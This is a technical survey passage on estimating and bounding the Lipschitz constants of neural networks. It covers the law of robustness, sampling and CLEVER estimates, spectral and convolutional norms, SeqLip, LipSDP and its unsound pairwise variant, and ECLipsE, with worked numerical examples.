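One response to the failure of norm-based bounds is to measure the Jacobians that occur on the training data and drop the product altogether. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, proved a bound of this type for networks with smooth activation functions. Let S be the largest norm, over the training set, of the Jacobian between any two layers, and let T be the largest length of any input or list of hidden values. If S and T are at least 1 and every training example has margin at least γ, the main term of their simplified bound is

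(S/γ + k³S²) × T × V / √n,

where V depends on a sum of the layers' weight norms, not on their product. Depth enters as k³ instead of as an exponential.

The usual theorems need a set of functions fixed in advance, but S is known only after training. Wei and Ma's proof solves this problem by changing the loss. Wherever a Jacobian or a hidden value exceeds its limit, the new loss rises smoothly to its maximum of 1. Nothing exceeds the limits on the training data, so the training loss stays the same. Elsewhere the new loss is at least as high as the old one, so a bound on it also bounds the true error.

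This addresses the exponential growth in depth but only part of Nagarajan and Kolter's objection. V still contains weight norms, and in their experiments the weights' distance from zero grew with n. The proof also bounds the generalisation gap for a whole set of functions at once, the technique their counterexamples target.

### Penalising the Jacobian

None of the correlations above shows that a small Jacobian causes good generalisation. Data augmentation, for example, may reduce both the Jacobian norm and the gap without the one affecting the other. A more direct test is to change the Jacobian on purpose, by adding a penalty to the training objective:

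training loss + λ × (average of ‖J(x)‖² over the training inputs).

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Novak and colleagues cite work from 2011 and 2017 that penalised the Frobenius norm in this way. Wei and Ma penalised Jacobians inside the network, as their bound suggested, and report that this improved test performance.

Training with a Jacobian penalty gives better evidence than a correlation, because the experimenter chose the penalty and could leave the rest of the training recipe unchanged. But it shows only that the penalty helps, which may not be because the Jacobian is smaller, since the penalty also affects the weights, the margins and the course of optimisation. If the penalty applies to the softmax probabilities, the network can reduce it by becoming more confident, without making the scores less sensitive to the input. Isolating the Jacobian's effect would require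 comparing networks with different Jacobian norms but the same margins and training loss.

Jiang and colleagues argue that a negative result would also be hard to interpret. They say the penalty may make the training problem harder to solve, so that the network never reaches a good fit, or ordinary training may already favour the same functions, so that the penalty adds nothing. For these reasons they chose controlled correlations over penalties, though they call their method only a small step towards establishing causes.

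### The law of robustness

A different kind of theorem asks how steep a network must be if it has fitted noise. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions must have a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of order at least

√(nd / p).

Fitting n examples generally takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded takes about nd, where d is the input dimension.

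The proof begins with a single function f of Lipschitz constant L and random labels of +1 or −1. In many dimensions, a slowly changing function is nearly constant on most inputs, so it cannot be close to +1 on a large share of them and close to −1 on another large share. The rarer of the two values has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). To fit n examples with both labels well represented, f must be close to the rarer value on many of them, which has probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). The chance that any of N such functions fits is at most N times as large. A model with p parameters behaves like a collection of N functions, where ln N is about p up to logarithmic factors. A fit is therefore extremely unlikely unless L² is at least of order nd/p.

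For a training set the size of CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, and a network with 10 million parameters, this gives

√(50,000 × 3,072 / 10,000,000) ≈ 3.9.

With four times as many parameters, the figure of 3.9 would halve, and it would reach 1 at about 154 million parameters. The calculation assumes input vectors scaled to a length of about 1. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the input vectors are about 28 times as long, and the figure falls from 3.9 to 0.14.

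These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which matter a great deal. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) restates the theorem with every constant explicit. Even with the most favourable values for the quantities left open, and inputs as well behaved as a suitably scaled Gaussian, the proven lower bound for this example is about 0.004. The formula describes how the required steepness scales with n, d and p, but nobody has proved 3.9 as a lower bound for a CIFAR-10 network.

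The theorem also has conditions:

- The labels contain real noise, with average variance σ² > 0, and the model's mean squared training error is below σ² by some amount ε. The full bound has an extra factor ε/σ, so it vanishes for a model that stops training at the noise level.
- The outputs depend smoothly on the parameters, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. This is the property that slowly changing functions are nearly constant. The chance that such a function differs from its mean by more than t must be at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)) for some constant c.

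Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy the last condition, but photographs may not. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds for real data with d replaced by a smaller effective dimension. If the effective dimension were a hundredth of 3,072, the 3.9 above would drop to 0.39. In a comparison they call "highly speculative", they estimate that a robust ImageNet model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

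Later work has relaxed the conditions, but with weaker bounds or new restrictions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops isoperimetry and allows any inputs in a bounded region. Peter reports that the bound then has order √(n/p), which does not depend on the dimension d, so the CIFAR-10 example gives 0.07 instead of 3.9. Peter's own theorem recovers the factor d for inputs with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows, but only if the number of parameters, times a logarithmic factor, is at most 61n. For 50,000 images, that limit is about 3 million, so the example with 10 million parameters exceeds it and gets a weaker bound. Peter also reports that in July 2026 Shmalo proved the original conjecture for two-layer networks with weights of any size, losing only one logarithmic factor.

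A network can have as many parameters as the law requires and still be steep. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters are enough in principle, by placing a smooth bump of the right height at each training input, but ordinary training need not find such a function. Peter cites a 2023 analysis in which random-features models, which train only their last layer, stayed sensitive to small input changes however many parameters they had.

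## A first estimate: sampled gradients from below, layer norms from above

The law of robustness does not determine how steep a particular trained network is. The quickest way to find out is to bracket its Lipschitz constant, with the largest Jacobian norm at a sample of inputs as the lower bound and the product bound as the upper. The gap between them shows how much a slower method could improve the estimate.

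### Sampling and searching for steep points

Sampling means computing the Jacobian by backpropagation at many random inputs and keeping the largest norm. For the ramp function between −10 and 10, 20 random samples miss the slope 36% of the time, and it takes 90 to bring this risk below 1%. Sampling becomes much less reliable with more input dimensions. If the steep part of a network with 784 input pixels spans half the range of every pixel, it fills only 1 part in 10²³⁶ of the input space, so random samples will almost certainly never land in it.

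An obvious improvement is gradient ascent, which moves the input step by step in the direction that increases the Jacobian norm. This works for smooth activation functions, but Scaman and Virmaux (2018) point out in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that it fails for ReLU networks, because their Jacobian is constant on each linear region. For example, the ramp function has slope 0 at x = 3 and at all nearby points, so there is no uphill direction.

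A search over pairs of points can avoid this problem. The points −1 and 3 have outputs 0 and 1, so the ratio of output change to input change is 1/4. Moving either point inwards raises the ratio until the pair reaches 0 and 1, where it equals the exact Lipschitz constant of 1. But if both points start on the same flat section, the search stays stuck at a ratio of 0.

Scaman and Virmaux tried simulated annealing, which makes random moves and sometimes accepts a worse point to escape local maxima. They tested it on small ReLU networks with two inputs, for which a fine grid search comes close to the exact constant. On a ten-layer network, annealing gave a norm of 5.8, compared with 17.1 from the grid search and 10.0 from checking only the training inputs.

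Nazarov and colleagues adapt a method for deciding which slot machine a gambler should try next. Their algorithm divides the region into boxes and takes each new sample from the box with the highest score. The score is the largest Jacobian norm found in the box so far plus a bonus that is larger for boxes with few samples and widely varying norms. Every so often, the algorithm cuts a promising box in half. The result converges to the true constant as the number of samples grows, but there is no guarantee for any finite number of samples.

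They compared their algorithm with an exact method on networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7. With one or two hidden layers of 8 units, uniform and adaptive sampling were both within 0.3% of the exact constant. With two hidden layers of 20 units, the estimate from 150,000 samples was 20.7% too low with uniform sampling and 17.0% too low with adaptive sampling. The adaptive method took 45 seconds and the exact method took 6. The gain from adaptive sampling may be small because the intervals between cuts grow exponentially. If they double each time, as in the paper's other experiments, 150,000 samples allow only 17 cuts, which leaves the ranges of at least 767 of the 784 pixels undivided.

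On a network with five hidden layers of 8 units each, the exact method ran out of time. Sampling gave a lower bound of 94 on the Lipschitz constant, and semidefinite programming gave an upper bound of 429. Nazarov and colleagues attribute the gap to a loose upper bound, but the samples may equally have missed the steepest region.

### CLEVER and its critics

A sample maximum is usually too low. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) estimated by how much, using a score called CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness). The score relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, approaches a limiting distribution, that distribution must belong to one of three families. CLEVER uses the reverse Weibull family, the only one with a highest possible value.

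For a given image and rival class, CLEVER works as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the image, compute the gradient norm of the gap between the two class scores at each point, and record the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times and fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima.
3. Take the upper end of the fitted distribution as the local Lipschitz constant.
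4. Divide the gap at the image by this constant, and cap the result at 5.

This requires 512,000 gradients, but it works for networks of any size. For a 50-layer ImageNet network and random rival classes, the average score was 0.30, while the smallest changes that an attack found averaged 0.65. An older method, which extrapolates from slopes between pairs of points, did much worse. For a convolutional network on MNIST, with the runner-up as the rival class, it gave an average of 7.9 and CLEVER gave 0.99, while an attack succeeded with a change of only 1.5.

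CLEVER is meant to estimate a lower bound on the smallest adversarial change, so a score is too high if an attack succeeds with a change smaller than the score. For Inception-v3, another ImageNet network, this happened for 15% to 25% of images, depending on how Weng and colleagues chose the rival class. For the two other ImageNet networks, it happened for at most 4%. The true error rates may be higher, since a stronger attack could find more errors.

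The theory also fits ReLU networks badly. The gradient norm of a ReLU network takes only finitely many values, so with enough samples per batch, every batch has the same maximum and there is no variation to fit a distribution to. For the ramp function, each batch maximum is either 0 or 1. Large networks have so many linear regions that this rarely matters in practice, and Weng and colleagues found the maxima statistically compatible with a reverse Weibull distribution for nearly all images. But a good fit to the sampled maxima is weak evidence about gradient norms that the sampling missed.

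Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a counterexample. The counterexample is an ordinary, vulnerable network with an added staircase function that rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels. The network is still vulnerable, but its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps. CLEVER therefore samples only zero gradients and returns its maximum score of 5.

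CLEVER is intended only for Lipschitz functions, which excludes staircase functions. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with very steep ramps, which make the function Lipschitz but are just as easy to miss by sampling. If the ramps take up a trillionth of each step, the chance that any pixel in the 512,000 samples of a 784-pixel image lands on one is about 0.0004. A gradient can also be hidden by accident, for example when a sigmoid unit saturates and the computer rounds its gradient to zero. CLEVER does not detect hidden gradients, so a high score may result from one even if the network is not robust.

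The reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), stresses that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network works. CLEVER uses the scores before the softmax, so saturation of the softmax doesn't affect it. If the network contains a staircase, the designer can keep it in the forward pass and treat it as the identity in the backward pass. In a test of this approach on a 121-layer ImageNet network, masking layers no longer made the network look more robust. With the runner-up as the rival class, the average score was 0.142 for the original network, 0.102 after rounding colours to 3 bits and 0.115 after JPEG compression.

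The reply only works for masking that the designer knows about, an exception Goodfellow had already allowed for. The corrected score also doesn't account for the jumps in the rounded network, where a tiny input change can have a large effect. CLEVER is useful for comparing networks, but it cannot certify a radius.

The same reply introduces a second-order score for smooth networks. If the gap between two class scores is *γ* at the image, its gradient there has norm *b*, and its second derivatives nearby have norm at most *a*, then the gap at distance *r* is at least *γ* − *br* − *ar*²/2. The score is the distance at which this expression reaches zero. On a CIFAR-10 network with the runner-up as the rival class, it averaged 0.026, against 0.024 for the original score and 0.101 for an attack. Weng and colleagues estimate the bound *a* by sampling, so this score is not a guarantee either.

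### Norms of linear and convolutional layers

An upper bound starts with the spectral norm of each weight matrix W. The standard way to compute it is power iteration, which starts from a random vector v of length 1 and repeatedly replaces v with WᵀWv, rescaled to length 1. This turns v towards the direction that W stretches most, so ‖Wv‖ approaches the spectral norm. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.9 has spectral norm 1. Starting from a vector with equal entries, the first three estimates are 0.951, 0.962 and 0.971.

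All of these values are too low, because W cannot stretch any vector by more than its spectral norm. Power iteration therefore gives a lower bound at every step, although Luo and colleagues describe it as an upper-bound estimate. They also state that the error shrinks at least as fast as (σ₂/σ₁)ᵀ after T steps, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values, so convergence can be slow when these are close. If the starting vector is (0, 1), every step gives 0.9 and the estimate never reaches σ₁.

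These errors multiply across layers. Suppose a ten-layer ReLU network has this diagonal matrix in every layer and no biases. Its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, but the product of ten estimates of 0.962 is 0.68. A certified radius based on this number would be almost 50% too large.

Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It uses the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared singular values and so is never smaller than the largest one. Replacing W by WᵀW squares every singular value, which makes the largest one more dominant. After k such replacements, the bound is the Frobenius norm of the result, raised to the power 1/2ᵏ. For the same diagonal matrix, this gives

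- √(1 + 0.9²) = 1.345 with no replacement
- (1 + 0.9⁴)^(1/4) = 1.134 after one
- (1 + 0.9⁸)^(1/8) = 1.046 after two
- (1 + 0.9¹⁶)^(1/16) = 1.011 after three.

The iteration can stop at any step and still give a valid upper bound, apart from rounding error. If W has m non-zero singular values, the bound after k replacements is too high by a factor of at most m^(1/2ᵏ⁺¹). For m = 1,000 and ten replacements, it is at most 0.34% too high. Each step multiplies two matrices, which takes more computation than the matrix-vector products of power iteration, and the program has to rescale the entries to prevent overflow.

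Without any replacements, the Frobenius norm is much too loose. For the ten-layer network with two inputs, Scaman and Virmaux report a product of 7.3 million with Frobenius norms and 19,248 with spectral norms.

A convolution is also a linear map, but its matrix W is usually too large to write down. A layer with a 3 × 3 kernel that maps 64 channels of 32 × 32 values to 64 channels of the same size has only 36,864 weights, but its matrix has 4.3 billion entries. Scaman and Virmaux avoid the matrix by computing WᵀWv as the gradient of ½‖f(v) − f(0)‖² with respect to v, where f is the layer. Any library with automatic differentiation can therefore run power iteration on a convolution, though the result still approaches the norm from below.

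The Fourier transform makes an upper bound possible. If the convolution wraps around at the edges of the image, the transform splits the huge matrix into one small matrix per frequency. In the example, these are 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64. The norm of the layer is the largest of their norms, and Gram iteration can bound each one from above. Most networks pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping around. A zero-padded convolution is part of a wrap-around convolution on a slightly larger image, so the norm of that larger convolution is an upper bound. The same bound holds for convolutions with a stride, which skip some of the outputs.

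A Lipschitz bound must use the norm of the whole convolution, because the norm of its kernel can be smaller. For example, a 3 × 3 averaging kernel has nine entries of 1/9, so its Euclidean length is 1/3. But with wrap-around edges, averaging leaves a uniform image unchanged, so the layer's spectral norm is 1. The layer's norm is much easier to calculate when inputs and outputs are both measured in the maximum norm. It is then the largest sum of absolute kernel weights for any output channel.

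### Pooling, normalisation and skip connections

Max-pooling replaces each small window of values with its largest value. Scaman and Virmaux list its Lipschitz constant as 1. This is correct for maximum norms, but for Euclidean norms only if the windows do not overlap. For example, if windows of two neighbouring values advance one step at a time, the input (0, 0, 0) gives (0, 0) and the input (0, 1, 0) gives (1, 1), so an input change of length 1 produces an output change of length √2. In general, the Euclidean constant is the square root of the largest number of windows that share a value.

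AlexNet has three max-pooling layers with 3 × 3 windows and a stride of 2. One value can belong to four windows, so each layer's Lipschitz constant is 2. Scaman and Virmaux report a product bound of 36.2 million for AlexNet. If they used a constant of 1 for the pooling layers, a sound bound would be eight times as large. Average pooling is linear and shrinks differences, with a constant of 1/2 for non-overlapping 2 × 2 windows.

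After training, batch normalisation subtracts a fixed mean from each channel and multiplies the result by a fixed factor. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest of these factors in absolute value. Merging this step with the linear layer before it can give a tighter bound. If that layer multiplies two channels by 1 and 0.1, and batch normalisation then multiplies them by 1 and 10, the product of the two norms is 10, but the merged layer has norm 1.

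Layer normalisation is harder to bound because it divides by the standard deviation of each input's values. Luo and colleagues show that its Jacobian grows without limit as this standard deviation approaches zero. In practice, software adds a small number to the variance, commonly 0.00001, which makes the Lipschitz constant finite but still large, at 316 before any learned scaling. Standard attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant.

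A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so a block with constant K becomes one with constant at most 1 + K. If K is 1, a chain of 27 such blocks has a product bound of 2²⁷, or about 134 million. If a network concatenates the outputs of two branches instead of adding them, and the branches have Euclidean constants K₁ and K₂, the combined constant is at most √(K₁² + K₂²).

For networks with arbitrary connections, Luo and colleagues derive a bound by multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and adding the products. AutoLip, a 2018 algorithm by Scaman and Virmaux, already computes this sum in one forward pass, though Luo and colleagues present it as new. They also recommend splitting the network wherever all paths meet, bounding each part separately and multiplying the bounds. They describe the result as much tighter, but it is exactly the same number if each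 part is bounded by the same path rule, because expanding the product gives the original sum. Splitting helps only if a better method is available for some of the parts.

### Why the product is loose

Even with exact layer norms, the product bound is exact only if the direction in which one layer's output is largest matches the direction the next layer stretches most. These directions usually differ. In the ramp network they are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, so the slope is 0 when both hidden units are on.

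The relu can improve the alignment by switching units off. With only the first unit on, the change becomes (1, 0) and the slope is 1, half of the worst case. Scaman and Virmaux calculated the best alignment the relu can achieve if the two directions are random and the layers are wide. The relu achieves it by switching off every unit where the two directions have opposite signs, which leaves an alignment of 1/π, or about 0.32. If each layer also has one singular value much larger than the rest, the product bound is too large by a factor of about π for every activation layer. Five linear layers have four activation layers between them, so the factor is π⁴, or roughly 100. Real layers are not random and have several large singular values, so the actual factor can be very different.

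### SeqLip

Scaman and Virmaux turned this analysis into a method called SeqLip. For a network with one hidden layer, it replaces the product ‖W₂‖ × ‖W₁‖ with the largest value of ‖W₂DW₁‖ over all diagonal matrices D that have a 0 or 1 for each hidden unit. For the ramp network, the four possible choices of D give slopes of 0, 1, −1 and 0. The SeqLip bound is therefore 1, which is exact, while the product bound is 2.

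The SeqLip bound is not always exact, because it includes combinations of active units that no input produces. Changing the second output weight of the ramp network to −3 gives relu(x) − 3 relu(x − 1), which has slopes 0, 1 and −2, so its Lipschitz constant is 2. SeqLip also includes the case where only the second unit is on, with slope −3, even though any x that turns on the second unit also turns on the first. SeqLip therefore gives 3, and the product bound is 4.5.

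Deeper networks have too many combinations to try them all together. SeqLip factors each weight matrix with a singular value decomposition and assigns the square roots of each inner layer's singular values to both the activation layer before it and the one after it. It then maximises over each activation layer separately and multiplies the results. A layer with 20 units has about a million combinations to try.

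The table compares results for the two-input networks, which have 20 units per hidden layer. The grid search gives a lower bound, but it should be close to the exact constant.

| Layers | Grid search | SeqLip | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.56 | 21.5 | 33.0 |
| 5 | 7.10 | 72.9 | 134 |
| 7 | 6.51 | 130 | 295 |
| 10 | 17.1 | 2,463 | 19,248 |

At ten layers, the product bound is more than 1,100 times the grid value, and the SeqLip bound is 144 times that value. SeqLip maximises over each activation layer separately, which brings back part of the original problem, since the worst cases of different activation layers need not occur together.

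Sources disagree about whether SeqLip gives a guarantee, and the answer depends on the version. If the program tries every combination, the result is a true upper bound, because the combinations that really occur are among those it tries. Luo and colleagues write that SeqLip produces certified global bounds, but they call it approximate elsewhere in the same review. Shi and colleagues write that its bounds are not guaranteed.

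For wide layers, Scaman and Virmaux replace the full search with gradient ascent, which may stop at a local maximum. For very large layers, they keep only the 200 largest singular values. Both shortcuts can only lower the result, possibly below the true constant. The error from gradient ascent was at most 1% wherever they could check it, which they could not do on large networks. Their figure of 5.45 million for AlexNet, down from 36.2 million, used both shortcuts, so it is an estimate. The figure of 820,000 for a ten-layer convolutional network on MNIST is also an estimate. That network has a product bound of 4.5 million and a largest sampled norm of 108.

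Scaman and Virmaux also prove a simpler formula, which Luo and colleagues reproduce. It uses only the two largest singular values of each layer and the best possible alignment between the top directions of neighbouring layers. This alignment is easy to compute exactly by multiplying the two directions entry by entry, summing the positive and negative products separately, and taking the larger total in absolute value. The formula is therefore a true upper bound even for wide layers, provided that the singular values are accurate. But it improves on the product bound only if the second singular value is well below the first. If the ratio of the second to the first is the same in neighbouring layers, it has to be less than about 0.41.

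## Tighter global bounds by semidefinite programming

SeqLip searches through combinations of active units, and in a deep network it treats each activation layer separately. In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) replaced the search with a single optimisation problem that covers all layers. Their method, LipSDP, is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex optimisation problem that requires a matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. Solvers can find the optimum in polynomial time. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) still counts semidefinite programming among the leading efficient methods for verifying Lipschitz bounds.

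### From slopes to a matrix

Take two inputs to the network, and let Δz be the difference between the values that a hidden neuron receives and Δh the difference between its outputs. For relu, tanh and sigmoid, the slope between any two points on the graph lies between 0 and 1. So Δh is 0 or has the same sign as Δz, and it is no larger. A single inequality expresses both facts:

Δh (Δz − Δh) ≥ 0.

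*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) points out that the product bound uses only the second fact, that Δh is no larger than Δz in absolute value. The absolute value function also has this property, although its slope can be −1. Replacing relu with the absolute value in the ramp network gives |x| − |x − 1|, which has slope 2 between 0 and 1. The product bound of 2 is exact for this new network, so a method must use the sign of Δh to get below 2 for the ramp's weights.

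For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂ relu(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, let Δx be the change in the input and Δh the list of changes in the hidden outputs. The hidden neurons then receive the changes Δz = W₁Δx, and the output changes by W₂Δh. To prove that √ρ is a Lipschitz bound, one has to show that ‖W₂Δh‖² is at most ρ‖Δx‖². LipSDP gives each neuron i a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 and considers the expression

‖W₂Δh‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2 Σ tᵢ Δhᵢ (Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ).

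The sum at the end cannot be negative for any pair of inputs. If the whole expression is never positive, the first two terms together cannot be positive either, which proves the bound. The expression is quadratic in Δx and Δh, and its coefficients form the matrix

```
Q = [ −ρI      W₁ᵀT        ]
    [ TW₁      W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T  ]
```

where I is the identity matrix and T is the diagonal matrix of the neuron weights. The expression is never positive if and only if Q has no positive eigenvalue. Since ρ and T enter Q linearly, finding the smallest possible ρ is a semidefinite program.

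The ramp network has W₁ = (1, 1) as a column and W₂ = (1, −1) as a row. With both neuron weights equal to 1 and ρ = 1, the matrix is

```
Q = [ −1    1    1 ]
    [  1   −1   −1 ]
    [  1   −1   −1 ]
```

This is minus the outer product of (1, −1, −1) with itself, so its eigenvalues are −3, 0 and 0. The Lipschitz bound is therefore 1, which is exact, while the product bound is 2. Written out, the certificate is an identity that anyone can check by multiplying out the brackets:

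(Δh₁ − Δh₂)² = Δx² − 2Δh₁(Δx − Δh₁) − 2Δh₂(Δx − Δh₂) − (Δx − Δh₁ − Δh₂)².

The left side is the squared change in the output. Each of the three terms subtracted from Δx² is at least 0, so the output cannot change by more than the input does.

A deeper network has one inequality for each hidden neuron. Each inequality links a layer only to the one before it, so the larger matrix has non-zero blocks only on its diagonal and directly beside it.

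### What LipSDP leaves out

The biases do not appear in Q, so the bound holds for all possible biases. For relu(x) − 3 relu(x − 1), whose Lipschitz constant is 2, LipSDP gives 3, as SeqLip does. The solution has ρ = 9 and neuron weights of 3 and 9. LipSDP cannot give a smaller bound, because the same bound must hold for relu(x) − 3 relu(x + 1), which differs only in one bias and has slope −3 between −1 and 0.

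For one hidden layer, LipSDP generally cannot give a smaller bound than SeqLip with a full search, because every combination of units that SeqLip tries satisfies the slope inequalities. But LipSDP avoids the exponential search and optimises the weights of all layers jointly.

Fazlyab and colleagues judged the tightness of their bounds by comparing them with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, ‖Wₙ⋯W₁‖. They call this norm a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, but for a ReLU network it can exceed the constant. For example, the function relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x and has constant 1, but multiplying its weight matrices gives 2, because the product treats both units as active when they never are at the same time. The norm is a lower bound on the values that LipSDP can return, since slopes of 1 at every unit satisfy all its inequalities. If LipSDP's bound is close to this norm,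 LipSDP has little room to improve, but the true constant may still be much smaller.

The method also covers other activation functions. If the slope lies between α and β, the inequality becomes

(Δh − αΔz)(βΔz − Δh) ≥ 0.

The sigmoid's slope lies between α = 0 and β = 1/4. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026), which applies LipSDP to a model of a power grid, notes that narrower slope ranges give much tighter bounds. MaxMin, an activation function that sorts its inputs in pairs, has no slope range for individual neurons, and *Novel Quadratic Constraints* derives separate inequalities for it.

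LipSDP uses the Euclidean norm for both inputs and outputs. Converting its bound to the maximum norm on the input multiplies it by 28 for an image of 784 pixels.

### The variant that failed

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions. LipSDP-Neuron has one weight per neuron, as above. LipSDP-Layer uses the same weight for all neurons in a layer, which is faster but can be looser. For the ramp network both versions give 1, but for relu(x) − 3 relu(x − 1), LipSDP-Layer gives 3.24 instead of 3. LipSDP-Network was meant to be the tightest. It added an inequality for every pair of neurons:

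(Δh₁ − Δh₂) × ((Δz₁ − Δz₂) − (Δh₁ − Δh₂)) ≥ 0.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that this inequality is false. The ramp network is a counterexample. When x goes from 0 to 1, the inputs to both neurons rise by 1. The first neuron's output also rises by 1, but the second's stays at 0, so the left side is 1 × (0 − 1) = −1.

The error is in one step of the original proof, where Fazlyab and colleagues shift each neuron's activation function so that it starts at zero, and then apply a lemma that requires all neurons to have the same function. Neurons that start from different values have different functions after the shift, so the pair inequality is guaranteed to hold only if both neurons start from the same value.

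If T contains only the pair term, with weight 1, the ramp network's matrix has no positive eigenvalue for any ρ > 0. LipSDP-Network would therefore wrongly certify an arbitrarily small Lipschitz constant for a function that rises from 0 to 1. Pauli and colleagues found the same failure in a two-neuron tanh network that approximates a cosine and has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.

LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer remain valid because they do not use the pair inequality. The reported accuracy of LipSDP-Network is not evidence of tightness, because an unsound method can return a value near or below the true Lipschitz constant without proving a bound.

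### Making the program smaller

The matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, so standard solvers become slow as the network grows. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) estimates that the computation for n hidden layers of m neurons grows as n⁴m⁴, so doubling either the depth or the width multiplies it by 16. Their later work describes the growth with depth as exponential, but this estimate is polynomial.

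Fazlyab and colleagues suggested cutting a deep network into pieces, bounding each piece with LipSDP and multiplying the bounds. This gives a valid bound for the whole network, but each cut brings back the looseness of the layer-by-layer product bound. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) adds that cutting a network between layers does not help when the layers are wide.

*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) shows how to split the matrix without changing the bound. It uses a theorem about matrices whose non-zero blocks follow a pattern like LipSDP's. Such a matrix has no positive eigenvalues if and only if it is a sum of small matrices, one for each pair of neighbouring layers, that also have no positive eigenvalues. For one test network, with 50 layers, two inputs and 50 neurons per hidden layer, this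 replaces a 2,452-row matrix with 49 matrices of at most 100 rows each.

Their method also had a setting that coupled nearby neurons to tighten the bound. According to a footnote added after publication, the counterexample means that only the version without coupling gives a valid bound in general. The counterexample does not affect the splitting.

Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, also exploit the chain of layers. They treat the network as a system that evolves over time, with one layer per time step, and solve the problem step by step. Their approach also covers convolutional and pooling layers.

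Another option is to change the solver. *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) rewrites LipSDP as an eigenvalue optimisation problem, which first-order methods can solve. Like neural network training, these methods take many gradient-based steps that each need little computation. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that this kind of reformulation keeps the optimal bound and needs much less memory than standard solvers. Wang and colleagues applied theirs to ImageNet networks. In practice, however, the computed bound may be far from the optimum. It was only 3% above the standard solver's on an MNIST network, but on some random networks Xu and Sivaranjani got values 10 to 100 times the product bound.

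### One step of ECLipsE

Xu and Sivaranjani's own method, ECLipsE, goes through the network one layer at a time. After layer i it has a matrix Mᵢ such that

Δhᵢᵀ Mᵢ Δhᵢ ≤ ‖Δx‖²

for every pair of inputs, where Δhᵢ is the list of changes in that layer's outputs. Geometrically, if the input changes by at most 1, the changes in layer i lie inside an ellipsoid whose shape depends on Mᵢ. At the input this ellipsoid is a ball, so M₀ = I.

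To get from layer i − 1 to layer i, ECLipsE chooses a diagonal matrix Λᵢ of positive neuron weights and subtracts the weighted slope inequalities:

Δhᵢ₋₁ᵀ Mᵢ₋₁ Δhᵢ₋₁ − 2 Δhᵢᵀ Λᵢ (WᵢΔhᵢ₋₁ − Δhᵢ) ≤ ‖Δx‖².

This holds because the subtracted term is never negative. The left side still depends on the previous layer's changes, Δhᵢ₋₁. Replacing it by its smallest value over all possible Δhᵢ₋₁ removes them and leaves ΔhᵢᵀMᵢΔhᵢ, with

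Mᵢ = 2Λᵢ − Λᵢ Wᵢ Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ Λᵢ.

The weights must be small enough to keep all eigenvalues of Mᵢ positive. After the last hidden layer, the Lipschitz bound is the greatest length that the output layer can give to any point in the ellipsoid:

L ≤ √‖Wₙ Mₙ₋₁⁻¹ Wₙᵀ‖.

With the best weights in every layer, this recursion would give the same bound as LipSDP-Neuron. But LipSDP-Neuron chooses all the weights together, whereas ECLipsE fixes each layer's weights before moving to the next. It solves a small semidefinite program to find the Λᵢ that minimises ‖Wᵢ₊₁Mᵢ⁻¹Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ‖. This objective accounts for only the next layer, so the chosen Λᵢ may be worse for later ones. The ramp network has a single hidden layer, so there are no later layers to account for and ECLipsE gives the exact bound of 1.

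The faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, needs no semidefinite program. It gives all neurons in a layer the same weight,

λᵢ = 1 / ‖Wᵢ Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ‖,

which makes the longest half-axis of the ellipsoid as short as possible. This half-axis is at most ‖Wᵢ‖ times as long as the previous layer's, so the final result never exceeds the product bound. But the formula ignores the next layer's weights and may therefore shorten the ellipsoid in the wrong direction.

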